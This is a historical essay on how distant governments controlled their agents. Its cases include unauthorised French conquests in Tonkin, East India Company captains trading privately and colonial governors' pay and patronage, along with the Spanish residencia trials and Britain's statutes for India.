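Two French naval officers, about nine years apart, carried out almost the same conquest in Tonkin, the northern part of Vietnam. France gave up the territory in 1874, after the first conquest, but took it after the second. *Inadvertent Expansion* compares the two cases to examine what makes a government refuse a conquest it had not ordered.

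In 1873 Admiral Dupré, who governed the French colony in southern Vietnam, asked Paris to let him occupy Hanoi. He offered to accept disavowal, recall or loss of rank if the occupation went badly. The colonial minister turned him down in a letter of 12 September. France had lost a war to Prussia two years earlier, and the minister wrote that it had "Not a single ally!" He thought the greatest danger was that British and German jealousy over Tonkin would cause trouble for France in Europe.

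Paris did permit negotiations, so in October Dupré sent Captain Francis Garnier to Hanoi to settle a dispute over a French arms dealer, with written orders to "abstain from any intervention". But Garnier told his brother he had "carte blanche". He took the Hanoi citadel on 20 November in under two hours and much of the surrounding region within a month. On 21 December the Black Flags, a force of Chinese river pirates, ambushed and killed him. Dupré cabled the news on 4 January 1874, calling Garnier imprudent and saying that he himself knew little about the situation. Three days later the minister ordered Dupré to hasten the evacuation, and French forces were out by February.

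In January 1882 a later governor sent Commander Henri Rivière to strengthen the small French garrison in Hanoi. The orders ended, "Avoid gunfire; it would serve no other purpose than to embarrass us." On 25 April Rivière stormed the citadel. The governor considered recalling him and asked whether the attack had been essential, but defended him to Paris. The colonial minister wrote in the margin of one report, "We cannot go back now!" On 5 March 1883 a new cabinet decided to take over all of Tonkin, by force if necessary. Later that month Rivière seized a port and a second citadel on his own initiative. The Chamber of Deputies approved money for the campaign on 15 May by 351 votes to 48. Four days later the Black Flags killed Rivière. The news reached Paris on the day of a second vote, which was unanimous.

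Anderson's explanation is geopolitical risk, which for ministers deciding whether to keep territory meant economic isolation, a regional war or a clash with another great power. French ministers feared Britain and Germany in 1873, but in 1883 they did not believe that China, which claimed Vietnam as a tributary, would fight. *Inadvertent Expansion* finds the same contrast in five pairs of cases:

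| Power | Accepted | Refused | What leaders feared in the refused case |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Florida, 1818–19 | Texas, 1836–37 | War with Mexico |
| Russia | Chimkent and Tashkent, 1864–66 | Ili valley, 1871–81 | War with China |
| France | Tonkin, 1882–83 | Tonkin, 1873–74 | Reactions of Britain and Germany |
| Japan and Italy | Manchuria, 1931–32 (Japan) | Fiume, 1919–20 (Italy) | Reactions of France, Britain and the United States |
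| Germany | East Africa, 1885 | Kenya and Uganda, 1890 | Conflict with Britain |

Risk can be added to the earlier sum. A 5 percent chance of a war that would cost 100 adds 5 to the cost of keeping the territory, so ministers keep it only if it is worth more than 7, and they hand back the one worth 4. If they put the chance at 1 percent, the threshold is 3 and they keep it. Their decision therefore depends on the danger they perceive. Anderson defines risk as an objective condition that leaders usually judge correctly, but the second Tonkin case fits his theory only if perceived risk is what matters. France's minister in Beijing had repeatedly warned about Chinese troops, and the cabinet recalled him. War with China broke out in December 1883. In the conquest and the war together, France had 4,222 soldiers killed or wounded in combat and lost another 5,223 to disease.

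Comparing the two Tonkin cases also cannot isolate the effect of risk, because the pressures to stay were weaker in the first. In 1874 royalists and republicans were fighting over the constitution, few politicians cared about Tonkin, and Garnier's death led to little talk of honour. The best evidence for Anderson's argument is the minister's letter of 12 September 1873. He gave European dangers as his main reason two months before Garnier attacked, so he was not inventing an excuse for a decision already made.

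Russia's decision not to keep the Ili valley in western China gives more mixed support. Konstantin von Kaufman, the governor-general of Russian Turkestan, sent troops there in 1871, although he knew that the tsar had forbidden conquests in Chinese territory. From the start, Russian officials told Beijing that they would return the valley once China had regained control of the surrounding region. Fear of war cannot explain this promise, because China was then far too weak there to threaten Russia, but it does explain why Russia eventually kept it. After a Chinese army reconquered the region, Russian ministers demanded concessions and worried about their prestige, but they gave way in 1881. According to Anderson, Russia then had about 5,000 troops in the area, and contemporaries believed that China had up to 180,000.

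Some governments refused conquests for reasons that had little to do with foreign powers. *Inadvertent Expansion* mentions that French leaders rejected Joseph Gallieni's annexation in Senegal in 1881 because they could not accept the terms of the treaty he had negotiated. In 1893 an American consular official helped organise a coup in Hawaii, but the incoming president, Grover Cleveland, had no interest in the islands. The British colonial secretary gave up the Transkei region of South Africa in 1835 because the land seemed worthless and the brutal treatment of its people had disgusted the public.

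In these cases W was probably low. Gallieni had signed a treaty and had no battlefield dead to honour, Cleveland could disown a predecessor's policy without losing face, and British opinion favoured withdrawal. A government may therefore refuse either because it thinks keeping the land is dangerous or because it expects to lose little by leaving. Anderson chose his five pairs to test his theory, so they cannot show how often each reason applied. Refusals did not always last, since the United States annexed Hawaii in 1898.

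### How ratification encouraged the next conquest

A delegate who expects approval afterwards has less reason to ask first. Asking may even harm him, because after a clear refusal he can no longer claim that his orders were vague. Dupré did ask, and historians have the letters refusing him permission.

Suppose a governor thinks ministers would approve a conquest one time in five if he asked first, but would ratify it four times in five once he had made it. A conquest they keep is worth 10 to him, and one they reverse brings a punishment of 10. Asking and obeying the answer is worth 2 on average, while acting first is worth 6 (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10). If ministers punish him only when they give the land back, the punishment must exceed 30 before asking becomes the better choice. If they punish him even when they keep the land, any punishment above 6 is enough.

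Governments could thus have kept the territory and still punished the officer who took it, to discourage others, but they seldom did. Public sympathy protected many conquerors, and Anderson adds that ministers were embarrassed to admit they had lost control. Ministers avoided a long public quarrel by accepting the conquest quickly and trying to hide how it had happened. As a result, other officers saw no sign that the government disapproved.

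Chernyaev seems to have learned that victory would excuse disobedience. He won praise for bombarding Suzaq and a medal for taking Chimkent, then took Tashkent against written orders. Morrison's *Russia, Khoqand, and the Search for a “Natural” Frontier, 1863–1865* (2014) also argues that he could count on ministers to endorse his actions afterwards as long as he won. But Chernyaev had been calling for a more forceful policy in Central Asia since the late 1850s, so the rewards may only have encouraged an officer who was already bold.

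Kaufman is a better test, because before leaving for Tashkent he told the tsar that he did not fear supervision and would not try to escape it. In 1868, about a year after his appointment, he conquered the khanate of Bukhara without permission. *Inadvertent Expansion* recounts that when the government ordered him to give it back, he refused to "commit such sacrilege" against Russia's prestige. Three years later he sent his troops into Ili. He may have learned from Chernyaev's success, or both men may have faced the same temptations on the frontier.

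A commander might also use a fait accompli to change his government's policy, even if he was unsure of approval. Rivière knew how Garnier's venture had ended, but the earlier refusal did not deter him. A few months after taking the Hanoi citadel, he wrote to a friend that he did not know whether Paris would approve, "but it does not matter". The following spring he wrote that his conquests would force the government to act on Tonkin. A delegate who cares enough about a policy may accept punishment to advance it.

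### Whether the capitals were secretly pleased

Ministers who could blame a disobedient general got the territory without the responsibility for ordering its capture. Some may have welcomed this excuse even if they had not planned it, as leaders do when they arrange plausible deniability in advance. If so, the general was less disobedient than he appears. Morrison makes this argument about Tashkent, pointing out that the story of uncontrollable men on the frontier absolved Russian statesmen and closely resembles the one the British told about their conquest of India.

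The governors of Orenburg and the War Ministry had favoured taking Tashkent since the late 1850s, and Morrison concludes that Chernyaev's assault was "at least tacitly authorised". A new governor of Orenburg had instructed Chernyaev to help the party in Tashkent that wanted to break with Kokand, and to make the city a Russian vassal independent of Kokand and Bukhara. Morrison doubts that Chernyaev could have done this without conquering the city and expelling its garrison. The interior minister, whom historians often quote as saying that nobody knew why Chernyaev had taken Tashkent, did not sit on the committee for Central Asia. In his companion article, Morrison argues that Chernyaev set the timing of the Russian advance but not its direction.

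Chernyaev overstepped his orders on timing. Miliutin had told him to wait for specific orders and reinforcements, and Chernyaev's letter of 2 May admits that he had not waited for the reinforcements. It is harder to say whether he also defied the government's aims, because the tsar and his ministers seem to have disagreed about Tashkent. Gorchakov seems to have sincerely opposed taking the city, because he argued against it in a memorandum to the tsar, where he had no foreign audience to reassure. Morrison thinks that Miliutin probably wanted it in the long run. The tsar opposed annexing it beforehand but celebrated when it fell. An officer serving such a divided government could disobey one minister while doing roughly what another hoped for.

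Several of the other conquerors also had a sympathetic superior. Ellenborough backed Napier. Dupré may have given Garnier spoken orders that contradicted the written ones. Nine days after signing the written orders, Dupré wrote that France would very probably have to occupy a position in Tonkin. Garnier may therefore have been following orders that Dupré gave in defiance of Paris.

The claim that governments secretly approved of these conquests is weakest for Peel, who condemned the seizure of Sind in a private letter to a cabinet colleague but said much less in public. A minister feigning reluctance would have condemned it more strongly in public than in private. Anderson still holds governments responsible for conquests they sincerely regretted, because they could have returned the land and chose to keep it.

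## Pay, private trade and patronage as controls on colonial officials

Ministers who were reluctant to punish a victorious general could still try to make obedience profitable. The English East India Company depended heavily on this approach because it had few alternatives. Its directors sat in London, while its merchants, called factors, lived in Asian ports and collected goods for the ships to carry home. *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade* (Erikson and Bearman, 2006) puts the distance at about 6,000 miles, or six to eight months' travel, so years could pass before the directors punished anyone. The directors also learned about Asian markets mainly from the employees they were trying to control. Factors wrote the reports, and the ships' officers who carried them home had months at sea to agree on a story.

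The Company tried oaths, and bonds that committed people to pay a fixed sum if they broke the rules. Edward Barlow, first mate of the *Delight* in 1682, described swearing not to deal in goods the Company reserved for itself, and giving a bond of £500 or £1,000. On how well people had kept the oath, he wrote, "let their own consciences be the judge". He later became a captain and a private trader.

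### What a Company servant had to lose

The Company let its employees, known as servants, do some private trade alongside their official work. Hejeebu (2005) argues in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company* that this trade and the threat of dismissal made the Company's contracts work, while salaries and bonds served little purpose. Servants used Company resources to keep their own businesses going, so a servant who was dismissed lost his business as well as his salary.

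Hill, in *The Agency Problem of Empire*, a study of colonial governors, sets out the arithmetic of such a threat. Leaving out interest, it comes to this:

loss from dismissal = B × (n − x)

Here B is what the delegate earns each year above what he could earn elsewhere, n is the number of years he expects to stay, and x is the number of years he keeps collecting before the dismissal reaches him.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a servant earns a salary of £40, could earn £50 at home and expects to stay ten more years. A dismissal takes two years to arrive. On salary alone, he would earn more if he were dismissed. If private trade brings him another £300 a year, B is £290, and dismissal costs him eight years of that, or £2,320. If the Company catches half of all frauds, the threat of dismissal deters any fraud worth less than £1,160. The Company would have to raise his salary to £340 to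 create the same threat through pay. Private trade costs it only the use of its facilities and whatever business the servant takes from it.

The right to trade may also have attracted better merchants. Casas-Arce and Hejeebu argue in *Job Design and the Benefits of Private Trade* that where reputations matter, giving employees discretion can strengthen their incentives and help an employer avoid hiring low-ability workers. Permission to trade is worth more to a skilled merchant than to an unskilled one, while a fixed salary is worth the same to both.

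Allowing private trade meant that servants competed with their employer. Some factors "borrowed" Company money for their own ventures, or traded privately under tax privileges that local rulers had granted to the Company. The directors therefore still had to separate permitted from forbidden private trade, and they found this hardest with their ships.

### Captains who took the long way home

In its early decades the Company took part in the "country trade", buying goods in one Asian port and selling them in another. It withdrew between 1667 and 1679 and left this trade to individuals, but it still gave officers and sailors space in the hold for their own goods on passages between Asian ports. This helped it recruit for badly paid work in which 15 to 20 percent of men died each sailing season.

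A captain could earn more from that space by staying longer. Some deliberately missed the season for sailing home and spent the extra months trading from port to port. The directors had allowed captains to carry the goods but not to delay their return. Because the directors leased their ships, they had to pay the owners a penalty for late returns. Erikson and Bearman report that these penalties may have cost up to 36 percent of a season's profits.

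Dismissal was probably a weaker threat to captains than to factors. The owners of the leased ships could sell the post of captain, and a buyer could leave it to his heirs, so the directors had limited say over who commanded. The directors did not fully reform this practice until the 1780s.

Captains did not record their illegal detours, so Erikson and Bearman inferred them from the routes of 4,572 Company voyages between 1601 and 1833, which included more than 26,000 trips between ports. For the years after the Company left the country trade, they classed a voyage as private trade if the ship stayed in Asia longer than the average for its season and returned to a port it had already visited. A captain trying to load and leave quickly had no reason to return to a port. They excluded voyages that only shuttled between two ports, because the Company sometimes hired ships out for such trips.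 Of 1,070 voyages between 1680 and 1764, 288 met both conditions.

Private trading required local knowledge, so experienced captains should have done more of it. When the captain already knew at least four of the regions relevant to his voyage, 27 of 41 voyages (66%) met the tests for private trading, compared with 66 of 367 (18%) when he knew only one. When he knew none, the share was 79 of 303 (26%), probably because newcomers missed the sailing season by mistake, which would make some of the 288 suspect voyages innocent.

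Erikson and Bearman then drew the trade as a network, with ports as points and trips as lines, and removed the private voyages to see whether it fell apart. Removing any voyages thins a network, so for comparison they removed an equal number of other voyages to the same destinations. They measured how well the network held together by its separate pieces:

integration = sum of (ports in each piece ÷ all ports)²

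This is the chance that two ports picked at random lie in the same piece. Forty ports in a single piece score 1, while a split into thirty and ten scores 0.75² + 0.25², or 0.625. Erikson and Bearman extended the scale above 1 for networks with more than one route between ports.

Removing the private voyages split each of the networks for 1712, 1720 and 1728 in two. The 1712 split was between India and Indonesia, and the other two were between the western and eastern Indian Ocean. In every four-year period from 1680 to 1764, removing the private voyages damaged the network more than removing the matched ones, and a simulation of 2,200 networks with randomly chosen voyages removed gave the same result. Private traders were also twice as likely as other captains to find new ports.

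### Whether loose control deserves the credit

Erikson and Bearman argue that these links gave the Company better information about prices and alternative suppliers when one failed. The Company trailed its Dutch rival in 1680 but was the largest commercial power in the East by the mid-eighteenth century. Its directors had not planned this. They urged captains to make a "speedy passage", complained about ships that missed the season and offered bonuses for prompt returns. The detours were overstepping when judged by what the Company's leaders wanted beforehand.

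The network result is less surprising than it looks because Erikson and Bearman identified private traders partly by their looping routes, and a ship that loops among many ports will connect more of them than one that sails out and back. They matched the comparison voyages by destination, not by number of stops. Their evidence shows that ships on looping routes connected the regions, but not that captains had to break the rules to do so. Company ships already linked India, Indonesia and the Middle East in 1620, when they still took part in the country trade under orders.

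Erikson and Bearman also measured connections, not profits, so we can't weigh the value of the network against the cost of the late ships. They support their case by comparing the English company with the Dutch East India Company, which kept the country trade for itself, ran everything through Batavia (now Jakarta) and failed to pursue direct trade with China. But the Dutch company later loosened its control too. Nierstrasz's (2008) thesis on its decline between 1740 and 1796, *In the shadow of the company*, describes how it freed trade on the Indian subcontinent while guarding its remaining monopoly. Strict control alone therefore did not cause the Dutch decline.

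Captains made some of their profits by harming others. In 1753 Henry Kent, captain of the *Dragon*, stopped for months at Madagascar instead of sailing straight to India. He took 74 enslaved people on board, crushed a revolt among them, and collected another 71 from a second Company ship. The Company was not officially in the slave trade at the time. Kent then missed the sailing season, so the Company had to pay for an extra year in the East. Erikson and Bearman's claim that the connected market had "benefits for all participants" cannot apply to the enslaved people on Kent's ship.

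Private business on land had larger consequences. In what Erikson and Bearman call a standard account of how British rule in India began, resident English traders who were dodging taxes drew the Company, and then the British government, into local politics, and neither could withdraw. Most of these traders were not the wandering captains, but the policy of letting employees trade for their own profit encouraged both groups.

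The Company's gain from the detours looks mostly like luck. A director in 1700 could see the penalties for late ships but could not foresee a network that took decades to form. But the captains' success suggests that the ban on detours was too broad, because captains knew of opportunities that the directors in London did not. The Company might have gained many of the same links by licensing detours and charging captains for the delay.

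### Governors' pay and the telegraph

The Colonial Office, the ministry that ran most British colonies outside India, could make dismissal painful by paying governors well. Economists use the term "efficiency wage" for pay set above what someone could earn elsewhere to make the job worth keeping. Hill reasoned that if London had set governors' salaries this way, it should have cut them when the telegraph arrived. Faster messages shorten the time an offender keeps collecting his salary before being dismissed, so a smaller premium would deter misconduct equally well.

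London cut governors' salaries little, if at all, when their colonies joined the telegraph network. Hill compared salaries in each colony before and after it joined, using 2,581 yearly records from 1864 to 1910. Pay fell by about £34, with a plausible range, based on the standard error, from a fall of £93 to a rise of £25. Average salaries ran from about £1,900 in the Caribbean to £6,000 in Asia, so even a £93 cut would have been less than 5 percent. Governors also earned less in colonies where more settlers died, although a governor who expects a short career needs a larger premium to fear losing his post.

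Hill concludes that London relied instead on giving settlers power over their governors. Between 1848 and 1923, colonies from Nova Scotia to Southern Rhodesia gained "responsible government", meaning local control of domestic policy. Settlers lived near the governor and suffered from his mistakes, so they could watch him and had reason to.

The salary figures weaken Hill's first explanation more than they support the second. London might have set salaries high enough to keep governors careful and never revised them. Hill lists the colonies that gained self-government but does not test whether their governors behaved better afterwards.

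Settlers could also encourage officials to overstep their authority. Hill's main example of a disobedient governor is Sir Bartle Frere, whom Hicks Beach complained he could not control without a telegraph. Frere governed the Cape, which had had responsible government since 1872. In the Zulu war, which cost Britain £4.9 million, he may have been responding to colonists who wanted cheap land.

### Governors with connections in London

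Because salaries varied so widely between colonies, the prospect of a better post gave governors a strong reason to please London. The Secretary of State for the Colonies assigned these posts, and until 1930 he could choose whom he liked. *The Costs of Patronage* (Xu, 2017) uses records of 456 governors in 70 colonies between 1854 and 1966 to examine how this power affected governors with social ties to the Secretary of State.

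Friendships are hard to observe, and able governors might make more friends, so Xu used ties that existed before the governor and minister worked together. A governor counted as connected if he and the minister were both aristocrats, had both attended Eton, had both attended Oxford or Cambridge, or shared an ancestor within sixteen steps on a family tree. Relatives sixteen steps apart are distant cousins, and some connected pairs may never have met, but such mistakes would usually hide an effect rather than create one.

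Xu then compared each governor with himself under different ministers. Ministers lasted about three years on average, while governors served fixed six-year terms, so a governor might report to a fellow Etonian one year and a stranger the next.

| Outcome | Difference when the governor was connected |
|---|---|
| Salary, whole period | 9.8% higher |
| Salary, before 1930 | 12.7% higher |
| Colony's annual revenue | 4% lower |
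| Spending on revenue collection | 8.9% lower |
| Spending on public works | 10.7% lower |

Connected governors earned more because ministers moved them to larger, better-paid colonies, not because their pay rose in the same post. The last three rows compare the same governor in the same colony. Only about 15 percent of the 729 appointments included a change in connection, so these results depend on roughly 110 appointments.

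In theory, connections could have improved performance, since a loyal friend might work harder for the minister. Xu cites research on China in which connected officials performed better. The effect depends on whether connections increase the career rewards for good work or substitute for it. Suppose hard work raises an unconnected governor's chance of promotion from 20 to 50 percent, but a connected governor's only from 60 to 65 percent. The connected governor then has much less to gain from working hard.

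The missing revenue was mainly customs duties. Xu read 405 years' worth of colonial laws and found that governors were more likely to grant exemptions from import duties when they were connected. The exemptions benefited the settler elite, according to *The costs of public sector patronage*, Xu's summary of the research for Microeconomic Insights. Lower taxes are not always a sign of bad government, since a colony's inhabitants might have preferred them. But connected governors also faced more reports of social unrest and more criticism in Parliament, and they received fewer honours.

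Patronage also affected the choice of governor. Xu used the six-year rotation of posts to predict when a colony would get a connected governor for reasons unrelated to the colony. Each additional year under such a governor reduced revenue growth over that governor's term by 13 percentage points. This figure includes both the effect of weaker effort and the effect of sending less suitable people.

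In 1930 the government handed the selection of governors to an independent appointments board. The minister still signed the appointments, so he kept what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, but he lost much of the real authority. After that the gaps in salary and revenue disappeared. The reform may not be the only reason, because the Depression began at about the same time and aristocratic connections may have been losing value anyway. Xu's salary result held when he allowed for changes in the importance of governors' earlier careers, but nobody can rule out every other cause when there was only one reform, at one date.

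### When rewards can replace close watching

The threat of dismissal works best on people who expect to stay. Hill describes two English companies that paid high salaries so that employees would lose more if dismissed. The Hudson's Bay Company, which bought furs in North America, had more success than the Royal African Company, which traded in enslaved people. The African company also demanded bonds of up to ten times an employee's salary, but disease killed so many of its men that almost none renewed their two- or three-year contracts. If the servant in the earlier example expects to stay three years instead of ten, the cost of dismissal falls from £2,320 to £290.

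The principal must also be able to judge the results, even when it can't see the work. The Hudson's Bay Company dealt mainly in one product and inspected all cargo entering and leaving the bay, so it could check for private furs without watching each trader. The Colonial Office could use each colony's yearly revenue as a rougher measure, but this gave governors little reason to work while ministers promoted their friends regardless of revenue.

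The threat of dismissal does not deter an official when a single corrupt act pays more than his job, even if he expects a long career and inspection is reliable. An employee who would lose £2,320 by dismissal has no financial reason to refuse a bribe of £5,000, even if he is certain the Company will find out. Once the Company ruled territory in India, its employees could extort land taxes, an abuse that Adam Smith attacked in 1776. Dismissal could not take back a fortune an employee had already made, and Parliament turned to new laws and the trial of Warren Hastings, a former governor-general.

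## Trials, inspections and laws that judged officials afterwards

Spain tried almost every royal official in its American empire at the end of his term, and the trial could recover some of what he had taken. *The ‘trial of residence’ in Castile and the Indies* (Heredia López, 2022) traces the practice to a thirteenth-century Castilian law code, which made judges stay for 50 days after leaving office to answer anyone they had wronged. The trials came to cover mainly district governors in Castile, but in America they covered everyone from district governors up to the viceroys, who ruled New Spain (Mexico and its surroundings) and Peru in the king's name.

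### Residencia, visita and "I obey but do not execute"

Spaniards called the end-of-term trial a residencia. A judge, often the official's successor, had a crier announce it. He questioned witnesses in secret, using a prepared list of questions, and also let anyone bring a complaint in open court. He then drew up charges, heard the defence and passed sentence, which could mean a heavy fine, confiscation or prison. The Council of the Indies, which governed the American empire from Spain, received the file and could confirm, reduce or cancel the sentence.

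A visita was an inspection during the official's term. The Council usually ordered one in a crisis, and the inspector worked in secret. He could investigate one official or a whole province, and could suspend officials. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, the visita was a police patrol, though complaints usually prompted it. The residencia combined a police patrol with a fire alarm.

*Autoridad y flexibilidad en la burocracia imperial española* (Phelan 2018, a translation of a 1960 essay) describes in detail how officials could lawfully resist an order by declaring, "I obey but do not execute." The formula came from the Roman idea that a ruler cannot will an injustice, so an unjust order must come from ignorance of the facts. The official acknowledged the king's right to command but took responsibility for suspending the order until the king knew more.

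An official who used the formula had to justify himself to the Council at once. The Council could amend the order or repeat it. If it repeated the order, he could use the formula again and hope the Council would drop the matter. An exchange of letters took one to two years, so two rounds could delay an order for up to four years. If he used the formula unwisely, he could lose his post or go to prison.

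In 1601 and 1609 the crown ordered drastic cuts in the work that indigenous people in Mexico had to do for settlers. An epidemic between 1576 and 1579 had killed much of the indigenous population, and the towns were short of food. The viceroys and the high court saw the point of the reform but expected it to cause famine in the towns, so they suspended both decrees under the formula "obey but do not execute". The labourers had no say in the suspension, which kept them doing work the crown had ordered cut.

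The formula only allowed an official to hold back, so Napier could not have used it to conquer Sind. A king who disliked the delay could still insist on his order, but by the time a government could object to a conquest, it had already happened.

### Laws that nobody could fully obey

Phelan took his explanation of the Spanish system from Andrew Gunder Frank, who had studied Soviet industry. In Frank's account, Soviet managers faced more demands than they could meet, so they chose which ones to meet and remained liable for the rest. Phelan saw the same pattern in Spanish America, where the Council told viceroys to protect indigenous people but also to keep the colonies profitable, and those profits depended on indigenous labour. Judges, treasury officials and bishops had powers that overlapped with the viceroy's and wrote to Spain directly, so he could not control what the Council heard about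 him.

Phelan argued that giving officials more rules than they could follow let a distant crown keep its authority while they adapted to local conditions. If an official has ten rules and can follow only seven, he has discretion over which seven to follow. But he will always have broken three, so the crown can punish him whenever it likes, and he has to work out which rules his superiors currently care about. In Phelan's view, the wide gap between law and practice was a necessary part of the system.

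Phelan's theory explains the labour decrees well, but no law required a viceroy to take bribes or sell offices, so contradictory orders cannot explain much of what the trials uncovered. The theory is also hard to test, because it fits about equally well whether an official was punished or not. Phelan offered it as a working hypothesis with few new data. If he was right that selective punishment kept officials attentive to the crown's real wishes, the crown should at least have punished viceroys who stole from it on a large scale.

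### What a corrupt viceroy risked

Judging officials after they had served seldom led to heavy punishment. *Controlar sin reformar* (Andújar Castillo, 2019) follows the trials of seventeenth-century viceroys through to the Council's final decisions. The Prince of Esquilache, viceroy of Peru from 1615 to 1621, faced 150 charges, including selling posts and taking money to let in contraband Chinese cloth. According to an estimate in the trial record, he had taken home more than two million pesos in jewels and silver. In 1626 the judge fined him about 500,000 pesos, not counting restitution, which was about a quarter of that estimate. The Council cut the fine to about 57,000 pesos, less than 3 percent of the estimate.

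The Count of Baños, viceroy of New Spain from 1660 to 1664, faced 178 charges and initial fines of about 400,000 pesos, which the Council reduced to less than 30,000. He later became the king's master of the horse and joined the grandees, the highest rank of the Spanish nobility. Andújar Castillo found no viceroy whose career ended because of a conviction. Connections at court mattered more than convictions, and a viceroy was usually better connected than the lawyers on the Council who judged him.

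In 1712 the Prince of Santo Buono, who wanted to be viceroy of Peru, sent one of the king's ministers a list of the ways earlier viceroys had enriched themselves. He proposed that the king let him make a fixed 600,000 pesos over three years by some of the same methods.

By then the crown had weakened its own reviews. From 1680 it used secret decrees to grant new viceroys a second three-year term in advance, so they faced no trial between terms. In the 1690s it began selling the posts. The Count of Cañete paid 130,000 pesos for Peru in 1696, though he died on the way there. A viceroy who had bought his office needed to recover the price, and the crown had already taken its share of the proceeds.

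Andújar Castillo concludes that the trials did nothing to restrain viceroys. His evidence shows that viceroys kept getting rich, but it cannot show how much more they would have taken without the trials. Spain's viceroys in Italy faced no residencia, so they offer a rough comparison. In about 1680 the French ambassador in Madrid described men returning from Naples with stolen millions, just as they did from America. This supports Andújar Castillo's view, though an ambassador's gossip is weak evidence.

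### Judges who reviewed their colleagues

*Una herramienta inútil* (Jiménez Jiménez, 2015) finds that reviews of lower officials also failed. It studies three judges of the high court in Lima whose reviewers cleared them despite known faults. One of them, Pedro García de Ovalle, had married a woman from Cuzco, inside the court's territory. This broke a law meant to keep judges free of local ties, but none of the nine questions for witnesses dealt with family. The witnesses instead recalled that he had twice sent back a gift of table linen and had refused some blessed bread rolls, so he may well have been honest about money.

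The trial of another judge, Álvaro de Ybarra, began four years after his death. The Council seems to have had specific suspicions in the third case, that of Juan de Peñalosa, because in 1680 it sent out 33 detailed questions about him. The reviewer did not put them to anyone until 1685, and his first witness was another judge of the same court.

Jiménez Jiménez picked these cases to illustrate failure, so they cannot show what usually happened. The backlog in the district of Cuzco is better evidence. In 1698 the trials of 55 district governors there were still pending, and nobody had opened a new one since at least 1681.

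Reviewers had little reason to be strict, because they expected to face a review themselves. A successor who exposed his predecessor's methods also made it harder to use them himself. In 1621 a crown lawyer named Enríquez complained that having the successor conduct the review meant sending "a pupil to come to terms with the master". He did not expect outsiders to do better, since they soon agreed on a price with the man they were investigating.

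The trials still worried officials, as Jiménez Jiménez concedes, and helped to mark a rough line between corruption that everyone tolerated and corruption that might bring trouble. Viceroys of Peru had particular reason to worry, because they went home at the end of their terms while the Lima judges stayed, and one of those judges usually conducted the viceroy's trial. A prudent viceroy therefore supervised the judges less strictly while he was in office, for fear of the later review.

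### Two inspections of Quito

The high court of Quito, in what is now Ecuador, underwent two general inspections in the seventeenth century. Ponce Leiva (2023), in *Las visitas generales a la Audiencia de Quito en el siglo XVII*, compares them:

| | First inspection | Second inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Dates, from start to sentences | 1624–1637 | 1691–1696 |
| Years under review | 34 | 10 |
| Cost | 80,878 pesos | 7,432 pesos |
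| Fines imposed | 151,598 pesos | 8,900 pesos |
| Fines collected | 57,064 pesos | Not recorded |
| Court's president | Fined 40,690 pesos, barred from office for six years | Died before the inspector arrived |
| Notaries | Two lost their posts | Two lost their posts |

The first inspector, Juan de Mañozca, came from the Inquisition and believed in severity. He suspended nearly all the judges and jailed the whole city council. Quito became so tense that the Council of the Indies removed him in 1627, and a second inspector finished the inspection. The president, Antonio de Morga, faced 73 charges and received a severe sentence, but he was old and had already governed for twenty years, and he died soon afterwards. The fines collected fell about 24,000 pesos short of the cost of the inspection.

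Mateo de Mata Ponce de León, the second inspector, was milder and faster. He called as many as 144 witnesses and finished in about 20 months. The Council then acquitted most of the judges. In a secret report sent with the files, Mata had concluded that the judges took sides in a feud among friars out of friendship, and that nobody had proved bribery. Ponce Leiva thinks this explains the acquittals better than leniency does. However, Mata had also become president of the court he was inspecting, so he would have to work with any judges he cleared.

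Notaries lost their posts after both inspections. After the second, one went into exile for forging documents and the other paid 1,500 pesos for trading openly. Judges were scarcer and better connected, and Ponce Leiva thinks the Council often preferred to discipline them quietly by transferring them. Before Mata arrived, the Council had already ordered two judges to move to less desirable courts. One pleaded age and poor health and stayed in Quito until he died in 1701.

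Ponce Leiva thinks the right of subjects to write to the king was the most effective check, because letters set off most inspections. The process could be slow, and nobody knows how many letters the Council ignored. In 1678 a notary in the small town of Chimbo reported fraud in the collection of tribute from indigenous people, which helped prompt the inspection that reached Quito in 1691.

### What the verdicts can show

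The largest count of outcomes comes from research by José Ignacio Fortea Pérez, cited by Heredia López, on 1,394 trials of district governors in Castile between 1558 and 1658. The great majority of the governors passed. They may have passed because they were honest, because the prospect of a trial kept them honest, or because the judges were lax. Those who failed could still get another post.

Defenders of the residencia point out that some officials lost their offices or large sums of money, and that a few were sentenced to death. It also gave people a peaceful outlet for their anger, though not everyone could use it. According to Tamar Herzog's research, as summarised by Heredia López, judges in Quito chose about thirty witnesses, nearly all from the local elite. Trials of the high court's members took place in the city, and the mostly indigenous rural population took no part. Judges who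 heard almost only from the elite were unlikely to learn much about abuses the elite had shared in.

### Britain's divided council

Britain began to regulate its officials in India by statute after the East India Company became the ruler of Bengal. The Regulating Act of 1773 put Bengal under a governor-general, Warren Hastings, and four councillors. The five decided by majority vote, and Hastings had an extra vote only in a tie. The Act forbade him and the councillors to trade privately or accept presents, and set his salary at £25,000 a year. It also forbade the Company's governments in Bombay and Madras to start a war without Bengal's consent, except in an emergency or on orders from London.

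Three of the councillors arrived from England in October 1774 and began outvoting Hastings. In March 1775 Nandakumar, a Bengali official, told the council that Hastings had taken bribes. Within two months Nandakumar was in jail on an old charge of forgery, and in August the new British court in Calcutta had him hanged. Historians disagree about whether Hastings had any part in this, but the hanging probably discouraged other witnesses. The three councillors kept their majority until one of them died in September 1776, which gave Hastings the deciding vote.

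Bombay's government broke the rule on war almost immediately. In 1775 it promised troops, without asking Bengal, to a claimant to the leadership of the Marathas, a confederacy in western and central India. The council in Bengal disowned the agreement, but the Company's directors in London approved it, which undermined the rule.

### The ban on conquest

Pitt's India Act of 1784 placed the East India Company's directors under a Board of Control made up of ministers and other privy counsellors. *Corruption and Malfeasance as a Catalyst for East India Company State-building, 1784-1858* (Choi, 2016) calls the board essentially a proxy for the crown, with oversight of the Company's government, army and revenue. The Act also declared that "schemes of conquest and extension of dominion in India" were "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation".

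The binding rule that followed was narrower. It barred the governor-general and his council from starting a war, or making a treaty that committed them to one, without express orders from the directors or their secret committee. They needed no orders if an enemy had attacked, or was preparing to attack, the British in India, a dependent state or an ally the Company had promised by treaty to defend.

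Some officials took the ban seriously. In 1795 the Marathas attacked the Nizam of Hyderabad, who was friendly with the British. The governor-general, Sir John Shore, stayed out of the war, partly because he read the Act as forbidding him to join it, and the Nizam lost.

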